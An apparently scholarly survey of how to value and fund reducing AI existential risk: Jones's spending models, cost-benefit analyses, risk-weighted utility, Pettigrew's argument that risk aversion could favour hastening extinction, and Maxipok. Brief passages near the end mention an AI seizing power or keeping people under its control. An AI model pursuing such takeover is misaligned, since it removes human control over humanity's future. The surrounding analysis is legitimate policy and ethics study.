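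The formula's units don't match, because it includes the safety that ten years of spending would buy but only one year of the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar of spending buys about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero in every other scenario in the table that leaves out future people. A rough calculation suggests that some spending would then be worthwhile in about a sixth of the simulations, instead of two-thirds.

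With the correction, safety spending is still worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's percentages now apply to risks ten times as large, so the best share is 8.3% of GDP if the starting risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites an earlier AI Impacts survey in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Giving weight to just one future generation, as large as today's population, justifies spending 2.7% of GDP even at a risk of 1%.

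The assumption about how much spending reduces the risk matters just as much, and nobody has measured that effect. The first few billion dollars of research could easily do far more good per dollar than the formula implies. If spending 0.1% of one year's GDP, or $85 a person, cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be worth $1,000 a person. So some spending on AI safety is well justified on selfish grounds, but Jones's model does not establish that we should spend as much as 1% of GDP.

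### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares AI with the pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans cut back economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. At the same ratio, a 1% risk from AI would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade, if the spending reduced risk as effectively as staying at home did. Jones adds that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount to give up.

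Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness but doubted its comparison with Covid-19. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he pointed out that Covid-19 was clearly killing people and that the costs of responding to it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggested also comparing AI risk with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

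He also questioned the survey estimates of the risk. The wording of questions can bias answers, and some critics object that AI Impacts asked respondents how worried people should be instead of analysing the risk carefully. The accuracy of the estimates matters a good deal if the case for spending is weak at a 1% risk and strong at 10%. Lashkari asked whether a planner who cannot tell which figure is right should prepare for the worst plausible one. Doing so would mean spending heavily, even if most experts thought the danger was small.

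His most important objection may be that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is built, for example by slowing it down. That would delay economic growth and medical advances, and Jones's spending model leaves out these delays.

### Prevention on an ordinary budget

Shulman and Thornley ask, without a formal model, whether a list of specific measures would pass the test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. Over ten years, this gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

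Their measures include better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect all of these together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
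2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them is $517 billion. The benefits of the measures therefore exceed the costs even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. Under less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

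Shulman and Thornley reach a much more favourable result than the corrected version of Jones's baseline because they expect the same spending to reduce the risk by much more. They assume that $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, that sum would reduce it by only 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. Their figure seems plausible, but it is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

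Their package is also mostly about pandemics. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, and estimate that spending was less than $100 million a year when they wrote. On their assumptions, this part of the package would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. Even someone who thinks AI safety research is fairly unlikely to work could accept a reduction of that size.

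### What governments can ask of citizens

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use the argument from future generations to set their budgets, because it would justify huge sacrifices today for tiny reductions in extinction risk. A government that followed this argument might build underground colonies whose residents never left and pay scientists not to work on slightly dangerous technologies. Voters would soon remove a government that cut pensions and medical care to fund such measures.

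They argue that we would lose little by doing only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. The best measures for protecting the future also save many present lives, and each further measure achieves less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, or 1% overall. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would, on their own, reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point. If better monitoring has already halved the second chance, they would reduce it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

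Some measures, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild, would help future people but hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on these as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the US government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley's claim that the two approaches nearly coincide is convincing for research and monitoring, which cost each person little. It is less convincing for a long delay to superintelligence, because a delay could deprive people now alive of many years of life, as Bostrom's models suggest. A government that served only present citizens might launch superintelligence decades earlier than one that also served their descendants. Shulman and Thornley themselves list missed cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation.

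### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), an earlier paper by Jones, considers whether to use a dangerous AI at all. In its model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. A planner decides how long to run it, and if humanity survives, people enjoy the higher consumption for ever.

An American life-year is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Running AI for another year carries a 1% risk of extinction and raises consumption by 10%. The expected loss of life is at first worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain, so the planner switches AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner stops running AI when a life-year is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

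How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing:

1. If *c* is consumption relative to today, a life-year is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption.
2. This reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, so people are about 55 times as rich as now.
3. At 10% growth, that takes 40 years.
4. The total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%.

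A planner with this utility function would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to make people 55 times as rich if they survive. At a yearly risk of 2%, the same planner would never switch the AI on, because the first year would bring a 12% loss and only a 10% gain.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. They measure the speed with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, a life-year is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

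At γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a life-year at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. They would want to run the AI for a while even at a yearly risk of 2%, but the average American would not. Rich and poor people could therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about whether to run the AI.

It isn't clear which γ is right. Lashkari pointed to studies of how the value of a statistical life changes with income, which imply a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. At γ = 0.5 and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner would never switch the AI off, even as the total risk approached certainty. Accepting that result seems less reasonable than concluding that we can't use ordinary differences in income to judge fifty-fold gains.

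### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones also considers a planner who chooses once between launching AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and continuing with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, first if AI only increases wealth, and then if it also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
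|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, the average American already has a wellbeing of 6 on a scale where unlimited wealth would give 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better than it is today, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway. Extra years of life don't lose their value like this, because each one adds another year at 6 or 7. This is why Bostrom's models, which focus on lifespan, can justify such large risks.

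A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if AI also halves the death rate. With a much lower discount rate, the limit for unlimited wealth at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate is unchanged, but rises from 30% to 91% if it is halved. The limit rises because future people would live longer too, and because the birth rate stays the same, there would also be more of them. Jones shows that even without lasting population growth, a planner who adds up everyone's years would accept a 50% risk to double lifespans for all later generations. This depends on ordinary medicine never achieving the same result. If it would do so a century later, the gamble would risk the whole future to benefit only the first few generations.

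The limit also depends heavily on other modelling choices. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, an online post, assumes AI can raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year and finds limits from 8% to 52%, depending on how much value extra people add. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a much lower limit of 0.28% for a one-off risk, using γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year. Jones's formula gives about 15% with those numbers, so most of the difference must come from other assumptions, such as how much life itself is worth.

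### Making AI safer before using it

Jones notes that his model leaves out safety work, which might make it best to wait. Suppose researchers could reduce the yearly risk during a pause. His first formula then gives the following results at 10% growth:

| Yearly risk after the pause | Logarithmic utility: years of use | Total risk accepted | γ = 2: years of use | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
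| 2% | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

Under logarithmic utility, making each year of AI use safer raises the total risk, because the planner responds by using AI for longer. At γ = 2, the total risk rises at first, then falls as safety improves further. A pause that makes each year of use safer may therefore not reduce the total risk unless someone also limits how long people use the system.

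An online extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, assumes that the economy still grows by 2% a year when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15, because stopping the AI no longer means giving up all growth. The post then assumes that AI would bring growth of 30% and tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the planner is patient or the risk falls by the larger amount. In the best case, it increases the value of the future by 3.27%.

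The same post calculates the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In its original results, a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner was either patient or placed a high value on further wealth. After correction of a coding error, a pause is also worthwhile in some cases where the original results had none. None of these results include longer lives, which would increase the losses from both waiting and extinction.

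### Does fear of extinction make people short-sighted?

People usually care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, partly because they may die first. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that extinction risk adds to this impatience in a way that ordinary mortality doesn't.

Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying and *M* humanity's yearly chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), treating both risks alike. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can treat children as a replacement. If births match deaths, *m* drops out, but 1 − *M* remains because extinction would kill the children too.

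For example, with *m* at 1% and no extinction risk, the selfish person counts a benefit fifty years away at 61% of its value, and the parent counts it in full. If *M* rises to 1%, those shares fall to 37% and 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the danger is greater will have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will work, because those people would expect the danger to fall.

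That exception covers much of what matters for AI policy. If people discount the future by 2% a year for other reasons, a good life that continues indefinitely is worth 1/(0.02 + *M*) years at today's value.

| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future, in years | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 points | Gain from removing it entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 33.3 | 1.1 | 16.7 |
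| 5% | 14.3 | 0.2 | 35.7 |

The paradox holds in the third column, where a small cut in risk is worth less when the remaining danger is greater. It reverses in the last column, because removing a large danger is worth more than removing a small one. People who think they are probably doomed may have little reason to pay for minor precautions, but they have a strong reason to pay for a solution. Growiec and Prettner don't test whether people become more impatient when they hear about extinction risk.

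### When everyone may die at once

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, so multiplying it by a large risk can mislead. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million, which most people don't have. The amount also depends on whether people pay to avoid a risk or are paid to accept it. The next table shows each amount for the average American at γ = 2, as a share of yearly consumption for the rest of their life.

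| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No amount is enough |

For small risks, the three methods agree, so regulators can ignore the differences. At a 10% risk, the person would give up 38% of their consumption to avoid it but would accept it only if their consumption tripled. Above about 14%, no amount of money would compensate them, although a longer life might. If people have a right not to have such risks imposed on them, the last column applies, and a developer should have to offer far more than the standard price.

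A miner who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects other people to survive. If the miner dies, the family keeps the money, friends look after the children, and insurance may pay out. None of this is possible if everyone dies together. The higher pay shows roughly what the miner would accept for a small risk to their own life, but not what they would accept for the same risk to their children and everyone they know. However, extinction would avoid the grief that an ordinary death causes, because nobody would be left to grieve.

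Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad. He thinks the common instinct that they differ could justify stricter limits. Lashkari asked whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. The extra pay a worker gets for a slightly more dangerous job reflects neither catastrophe aversion nor the loss of later generations.

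A price that depends on what people can pay also gives less weight to the poor. Somebody living on $1,000 a year cannot give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, even though they would lose as much by dying as a richer person would.

Jones points out that AI companies impose huge costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. At $10 million a life, a 1% risk of extinction costs 330 million Americans $33 trillion, more than their country produces in a year. No company could pay that, and the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make developers careful, because nobody would be left to sue them after extinction.

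## Does aversion to risk favour survival?

Caution favours preventing extinction if extinction is the worst thing that can happen. But survival makes very bad futures possible as well as very good ones, so someone who cares most about avoiding the worst might conclude that humanity would do better to end.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

A person might turn down a gamble with a good expected value because each further gain is worth less to them than the last, as extra years of life may be to someone who already expects many. Or they might give extra weight to the worst outcomes, whatever those outcomes are worth.

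Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the difference with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which is 50 on average. It seems reasonable for her to choose the first reserve, even though diminishing value can't explain that preference.

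A reader of Pettigrew's forum post *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* suspected that somebody who chooses the 49 simply doesn't value 100 species at more than twice as much. Pettigrew answered with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a version in which someone prefers:

- a small benefit for certain to a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing
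- a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one.

Let the small benefit be worth *S*, the large one *L* and no benefit 0. If this person maximises expected value, preferring the certain benefit means that 0.02*S* > 0.01*L*, and preferring the 1% chance means that 0.01*L* > 0.02*S*. These inequalities can't both be true, whatever the benefits are worth. So if these choices are reasonable, diminishing value can't fully explain them.

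The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, permits both choices. As Buchak (2019) explains in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes. A risk function *r* represents a person's attitude to risk, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. The weight of each outcome is then

*r*(chance of something at least as good) − *r*(chance of something better).

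If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², bad outcomes get more weight. Suppose survival leads to a future worth either +100 or −100, and extinction is worth 0.

| Future if humanity survives | Value | Probability | Weight if *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +100 | 65% | 0.65² = 42.25% |
| Bad | −100 | 35% | 1 − 0.65² = 57.75% |
| Total value of survival | | +30 | −15.5 |

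Survival is clearly better than extinction by expected value, but worse with these weights. The probability of the good future would have to be above about 71% for survival to be better. Diminishing value can have a similar effect. If the good future were worth only +40, survival would have an expected value of −9.

Buchak points out that differences in attitude to risk matter most in one-off choices with very unequal outcomes, because repeated gambles tend to average out. Decisions about humanity's survival are among the clearest examples of one-off choices.

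### Pettigrew's case for a quiet end

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of all other futures rise or fall in proportion. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The last column shows the weights for *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

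| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable: 10 billion people for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value, with a gift to it adding about a billion units. The risk-averse weights reverse the order, making the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. This reversal requires only moderate risk aversion, since someone with this risk function would value a 50% chance of 100 new species about as much as 35 for certain.

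The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one but has only about a fifth of its weight. This is mainly because the happy future, which is the best outcome but an unlikely one, has a weight 316 times smaller than its probability. The weight of the miserable future, the worst outcome, is only 1.5 times its probability.

Pettigrew shows that the result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but it is much less stable if the long happy future becomes more likely. In the next table, the miserable future is always 100 times less likely than the happy one, and the rest of the model stays the same. The risk function is *p*^*k*, so a higher *k* means more aversion to risk.

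| Chance of the long happy future | Hastening extinction wins if *k* is above | Certain species worth an even chance of 100 at that *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 31 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 25 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

If a long happy future has a 50% chance of happening, people should favour extinction only if they are so averse to risk that they would choose one new species for certain over a 50% chance of 100 new species. Pettigrew's argument therefore works best against people who think a wonderful future is very unlikely but so valuable that we should pursue it anyway.

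### How likely is a miserable future?

One reader of the forum post thought even 1 in 10 million was too high, arguing that people in misery could kill themselves, and that rulers with enough control to prevent that could just as easily make their subjects happy. Pettigrew replied that people often stay alive out of hope, attachment to others or instinct, even when their lives are not worth living. Elsewhere, he points out that human wellbeing has risen for centuries, while the wellbeing of farm animals has fallen sharply and their numbers have grown greatly. Counting animals or conscious machines could make a long future look worse.

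He accepted that his result is "reasonably sensitive" to this probability, but said that more risk aversion would make up for a lower one. In his model, that is true only within a narrow range of probabilities. If the chance of the miserable future is below about 1 in 110 million, the Happy Future Fund wins for every *k* from 1 to 10. The miserable future then matters less than the middling one, which is almost certain. His argument therefore depends on whether the chance is nearer 1 in 10 million or 1 in 110 million, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

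Pettigrew himself looks for ways to resist the conclusion:

- Great art and science might make a happy future better without making a miserable one any worse. This could save the case for survival, but at *k* = 1.5 extinction still wins if such goods multiply the happy future's value by 2.5, and at *k* = 1.6 it wins even if they multiply it by 8.
- The existence of intelligent beings might be valuable however they live. Pettigrew rejects this, because he thinks we value people for what they can do and the people in the miserable future never get to do it.
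- Past generations wanted humanity to continue. He thinks they wanted it to continue in a good way, so we would not betray them by preventing a future of universal misery.
- Donors could improve the future as well as making it more likely. He lets both charities do this by doubling the odds of the happy future against the middling one and making the miserable future less likely. At *k* = 1.5 even a small cut in the chance of misery is enough for the Happy Future Fund to win, but at *k* = 2 the Quiet End Foundation wins even after a ninefold cut.

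He ends undecided about what to conclude, and says he doesn't want donors to change what they fund.

### Whose attitude to risk?

So far the argument applies only to donors who are averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a story about eight roped climbers. Their leader can take a dangerous route to the summit or lead the group down. If she falls, they will all be badly hurt. Five would take the risk and three would not, but she has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, and infers that anyone choosing for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Most people are averse to risk and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who likes risk should choose cautiously on their behalf.

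Buchak's own principle is stricter. She thinks that if we don't know somebody's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because it could rule out a risk on a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would object.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case more simply. The leader should descend because people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

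They also doubt that people's attitudes to risk show what is good for them. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the two preferences that Allais described. One policy gives Ann the small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of the large one. Another gives Ann the 98% gamble and Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit. Both prefer their prospects under the first policy. But we can arrange the policies so that each has a 1% chance of giving one person the small benefit and the other the large one, and a 99% chance of giving one person the small benefit and the other nothing. An impartial planner would see no difference between the two policies.

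Future people pose a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born ten years later would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. If the parents respect the attitude of whichever child they have, they will conclude that they should have done the opposite, because the cautious child's attitude favours the certain outcome and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

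*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both respects those attitudes and gives acceptable results when who exists could differ between outcomes. These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone should choose cautiously for future people, but they don't affect donors who are cautious themselves.

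Morality might forbid the donors' own caution if it is extreme. Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, but not every attitude. In her example, success as a musician is worth ten times as much as success as a lawyer, and she says it would be unreasonable to choose law if success in music were 98% likely. A similar limit could exclude the extreme caution needed to favour extinction in the last row of the table above. It is harder to see how such a limit could exclude the caution in the first row, since choosing 38 species for certain over an even chance of 100 is fairly ordinary.

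Another reader of the forum post thought the conclusion itself discredits the theory. The reader said ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world over a 1 in 10 million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future was far more likely. This is a good objection, but the reader left out that the wonderful future is very unlikely too in Pettigrew's model. Pettigrew replied that expected value also has strange implications for the distant future.

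### Would hastening extinction prevent misery?

Even someone who mainly wants to prevent a miserable future would usually have better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Suppose two projects cut the chance of misery equally, but one makes good or middling futures more likely while the other makes extinction more likely. The first is better whatever one's attitude to risk.

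They also doubt that anyone could bring about the painless end that Pettigrew imagines. People want children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that voluntary extinction would need everyone to take part. Violent methods could fail and leave survivors in a worse world. Rushing to develop dangerous AI, for example, might leave people living under its control instead of killing them. Pettigrew, by contrast, argues in an earlier version of his paper that safety work could make a miserable future more likely as well as a happy one, because researchers who study the worst uses of AI might give bad actors a blueprint.

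Risk-weighted expected utility also has the odd implication that immediate extinction can be better than waiting, even when waiting might prevent a gamble that the theory ranks below extinction. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisations on two planets both become utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. Humanity lives on one of the planets. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², each planet's future is worth −2, so extinction on both, worth 0, would be better. Humanity could die out now, or first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there, with a 50% chance that it can. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh calculate that dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so the theory recommends dying out now.

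### Maximin and precaution

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. It is the limit of Buchak's theory as *k* grows, because *p*^*k* approaches zero for any probability *p* below 1 and all the weight falls on the worst outcome. If survival had a 99.9999% chance of being worth +100 and a one-in-a-million chance of being worth −100, someone following maximin would still choose extinction.

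Precautionary principles are usually less extreme. The strong version that Buchak discusses requires serious measures against any serious harm we can't rule out. Critics object that this ignores the harms that precautions can cause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risk forbids everything, including doing nothing. For AI, such a principle would forbid both a launch that might kill everyone and a ban that might leave humanity without the means to stop a plague.

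Stephen Gardiner tried to answer such criticism in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) by limiting when maximin applies. He drew on conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls:

- people have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have intolerable results.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions even in the environmental cases it was meant for. The principle only partly fits the decision about superintelligence. Estimates of the risk run from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and most people would find extinction intolerable. But someone who is dying cares a lot about the chance of a cure, so the condition that people care little about potential gains fails. The cautious option also doesn't guarantee a tolerable result for that person or for humanity.

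According to Hopster, scholars agree that precaution is justified only against realistic possibilities, not far-fetched ones. Extinction from AI seems to pass that test, since many experts put its probability at several per cent. A billion years of misery is harder to classify. If we exclude it as far-fetched, extinction may be the worst case that remains, and precaution then favours survival. If we include it, precaution can favour extinction.

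### What is the worst case for AI?

If equally bad worst cases are possible whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, maximin can't decide between the two.

| Who counts, and the worst outcome | If someone launches superintelligence | If nobody ever does |
|---|---|---|
| A person alive now: an early death | The launch could kill them | An illness or accident could kill them next week |
| The species: extinction | AI could cause it | War, disease or an asteroid could cause it |
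| The species: vast, lasting suffering | AI, or people using it, could cause it | A permanent human tyranny could cause it |

A rule that also uses probabilities can rank one path above the other. In Bostrom's simplest model, a person expects 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. The risk function *p*^*k* weights each future year by the person's chance of living to see it, raised to the power *k*. Launching is then better than never launching if (1 − *x*)^*k* > 40/1,400, where *x* is the probability of catastrophe.

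The highest acceptable risk falls as risk aversion (*k*) rises, from 97% for someone who isn't averse to risk to 91% at *k* = 1.5, 83% at *k* = 2 and 30% at *k* = 10. It stays high because a cautious person also worries about dying early without a launch. The model's constant death rate exaggerates that worry for the young, so caution should make young people less willing to accept risk than these figures suggest.

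For the species, suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction and never launching it carries a 2% chance. Extinction is the worst possible outcome and has a value of 0. By expected value, never launching is better if the future without superintelligence is at least 92% as good as the future with it. At *k* = 2, it needs to be only 84% as good. Here aversion to risk favours the safer path, as most people would expect. Pettigrew reports that Buchak reached a similar verdict in a 2019 lecture, where she argued that we should spend a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on improving present health, but on improving present health rather than on raising the chance of a wonderful distant future.

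Suppose that some failed launches would leave everyone alive in misery, valued at −100, and that success is valued at +100. With a 10% chance of failure and *k* = 2, launching is worth 81 if every failure kills everyone, but 62 if every failure leads to misery. A cautious person who ranks misery below extinction should therefore care about how a launch might fail as well as how likely it is to fail. They might even favour a launch if they thought permanent tyranny was more likely without superintelligence.

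One reader of the forum post linked Pettigrew's argument to a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy. Karnofsky suggested that learning how to value a takeover by an AI with alien goals, compared with other outcomes, could be as useful as learning how likely it is. The answer could affect which safety measures seem worthwhile. For example, a measure might make an AI that seizes power more likely to keep people alive without ensuring that it treats them well. That measure is an improvement if extinction is the worst case, but if lasting misery is worse, it could make the worst case more likely.

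## Should survival come before everything else?

If survival comes first, a measure that keeps people alive is a clear success even if it doesn't make their lives good. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of modern technology, put survival first in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. People may risk their own lives, but humanity has no right to end itself, so nobody can take that risk on its behalf. Jonas was more lenient towards gambles to avert a terrible evil than towards gambles for an improvement. By his standard, a cure for ageing could not justify risking extinction.

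The aim of Bostrom's Maxipok rule is what he calls an OK outcome, one without an existential catastrophe, so permanent disempowerment counts as a failure even if everyone lives. But the rule applies only to impartial altruism, so it leaves open what people owe to their families, or to those whose rights a policy would violate.

### Where Maxipok comes from

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated how many potential lives humanity loses by settling space late. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion biological people, humanity loses more than 10¹³ potential lives for every second of delay. If the stars powered computers running digital minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

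Even so, Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who adds up all lives should make reducing existential risk, rather than the fastest possible progress, "priority number one, two, three and four". Stars last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of the total, which is about as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of never reaching them. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would waste far less. He noted in the same paper that someone who counts only existing people has to balance safety against speed, a problem he returned to in 2026.

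A second paper, from 2013, makes the case without assuming space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives 100 years, the future contains 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

### How strong a priority?

Someone who says that survival comes first might mean any of three things:

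- **Absolute priority.** The option with the lower risk always wins, and welfare only breaks ties.
- **A large weight.** Survival counts for a great deal, but enough welfare can outweigh a small enough change in risk.
- **A rule of thumb.** Reducing risk is usually the best way to do good, so altruists can normally aim at it without further calculation.

If reducing the risk of extinction took absolute priority over present welfare, we would have to accept a policy that condemned all 8 billion people now alive to pain and poverty in order to cut that risk by one in a trillion, or even one in a trillion trillion. Welfare would matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk, which would hardly ever happen, because almost any decision changes the odds slightly. A government could close every hospital to pay for a few more people to watch for asteroids, without considering the patients'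 welfare.

Even if survival has a very large weight, there is a limit to how much we should give up for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. If humanity's future is worth a million times the lives of everyone now alive, reducing that risk by one in a trillion is worth 8,000 lives, which is a lot for such a small change.

Jonas's rule comes closest to giving survival absolute priority. Every course of action carries some risk of extinction, so following the rule literally means keeping that risk as low as possible, whatever else must be given up. A more sensible reading would forbid only substantial risks. But then someone has to decide which risks are substantial, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering what people stand to gain. Bostrom's claim is much weaker. He describes Maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb, so a single case in which following it would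 be a mistake does not refute it. Critics have to show that following it leads to bad decisions often, or when the stakes are high.

### When a safer future is a worse one

Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi try to show this in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which they summarise in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. They accept that the long-term future matters most but argue that reducing existential risk is only one way to improve it. They define Maxipok more precisely as the claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any near-best action must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk.

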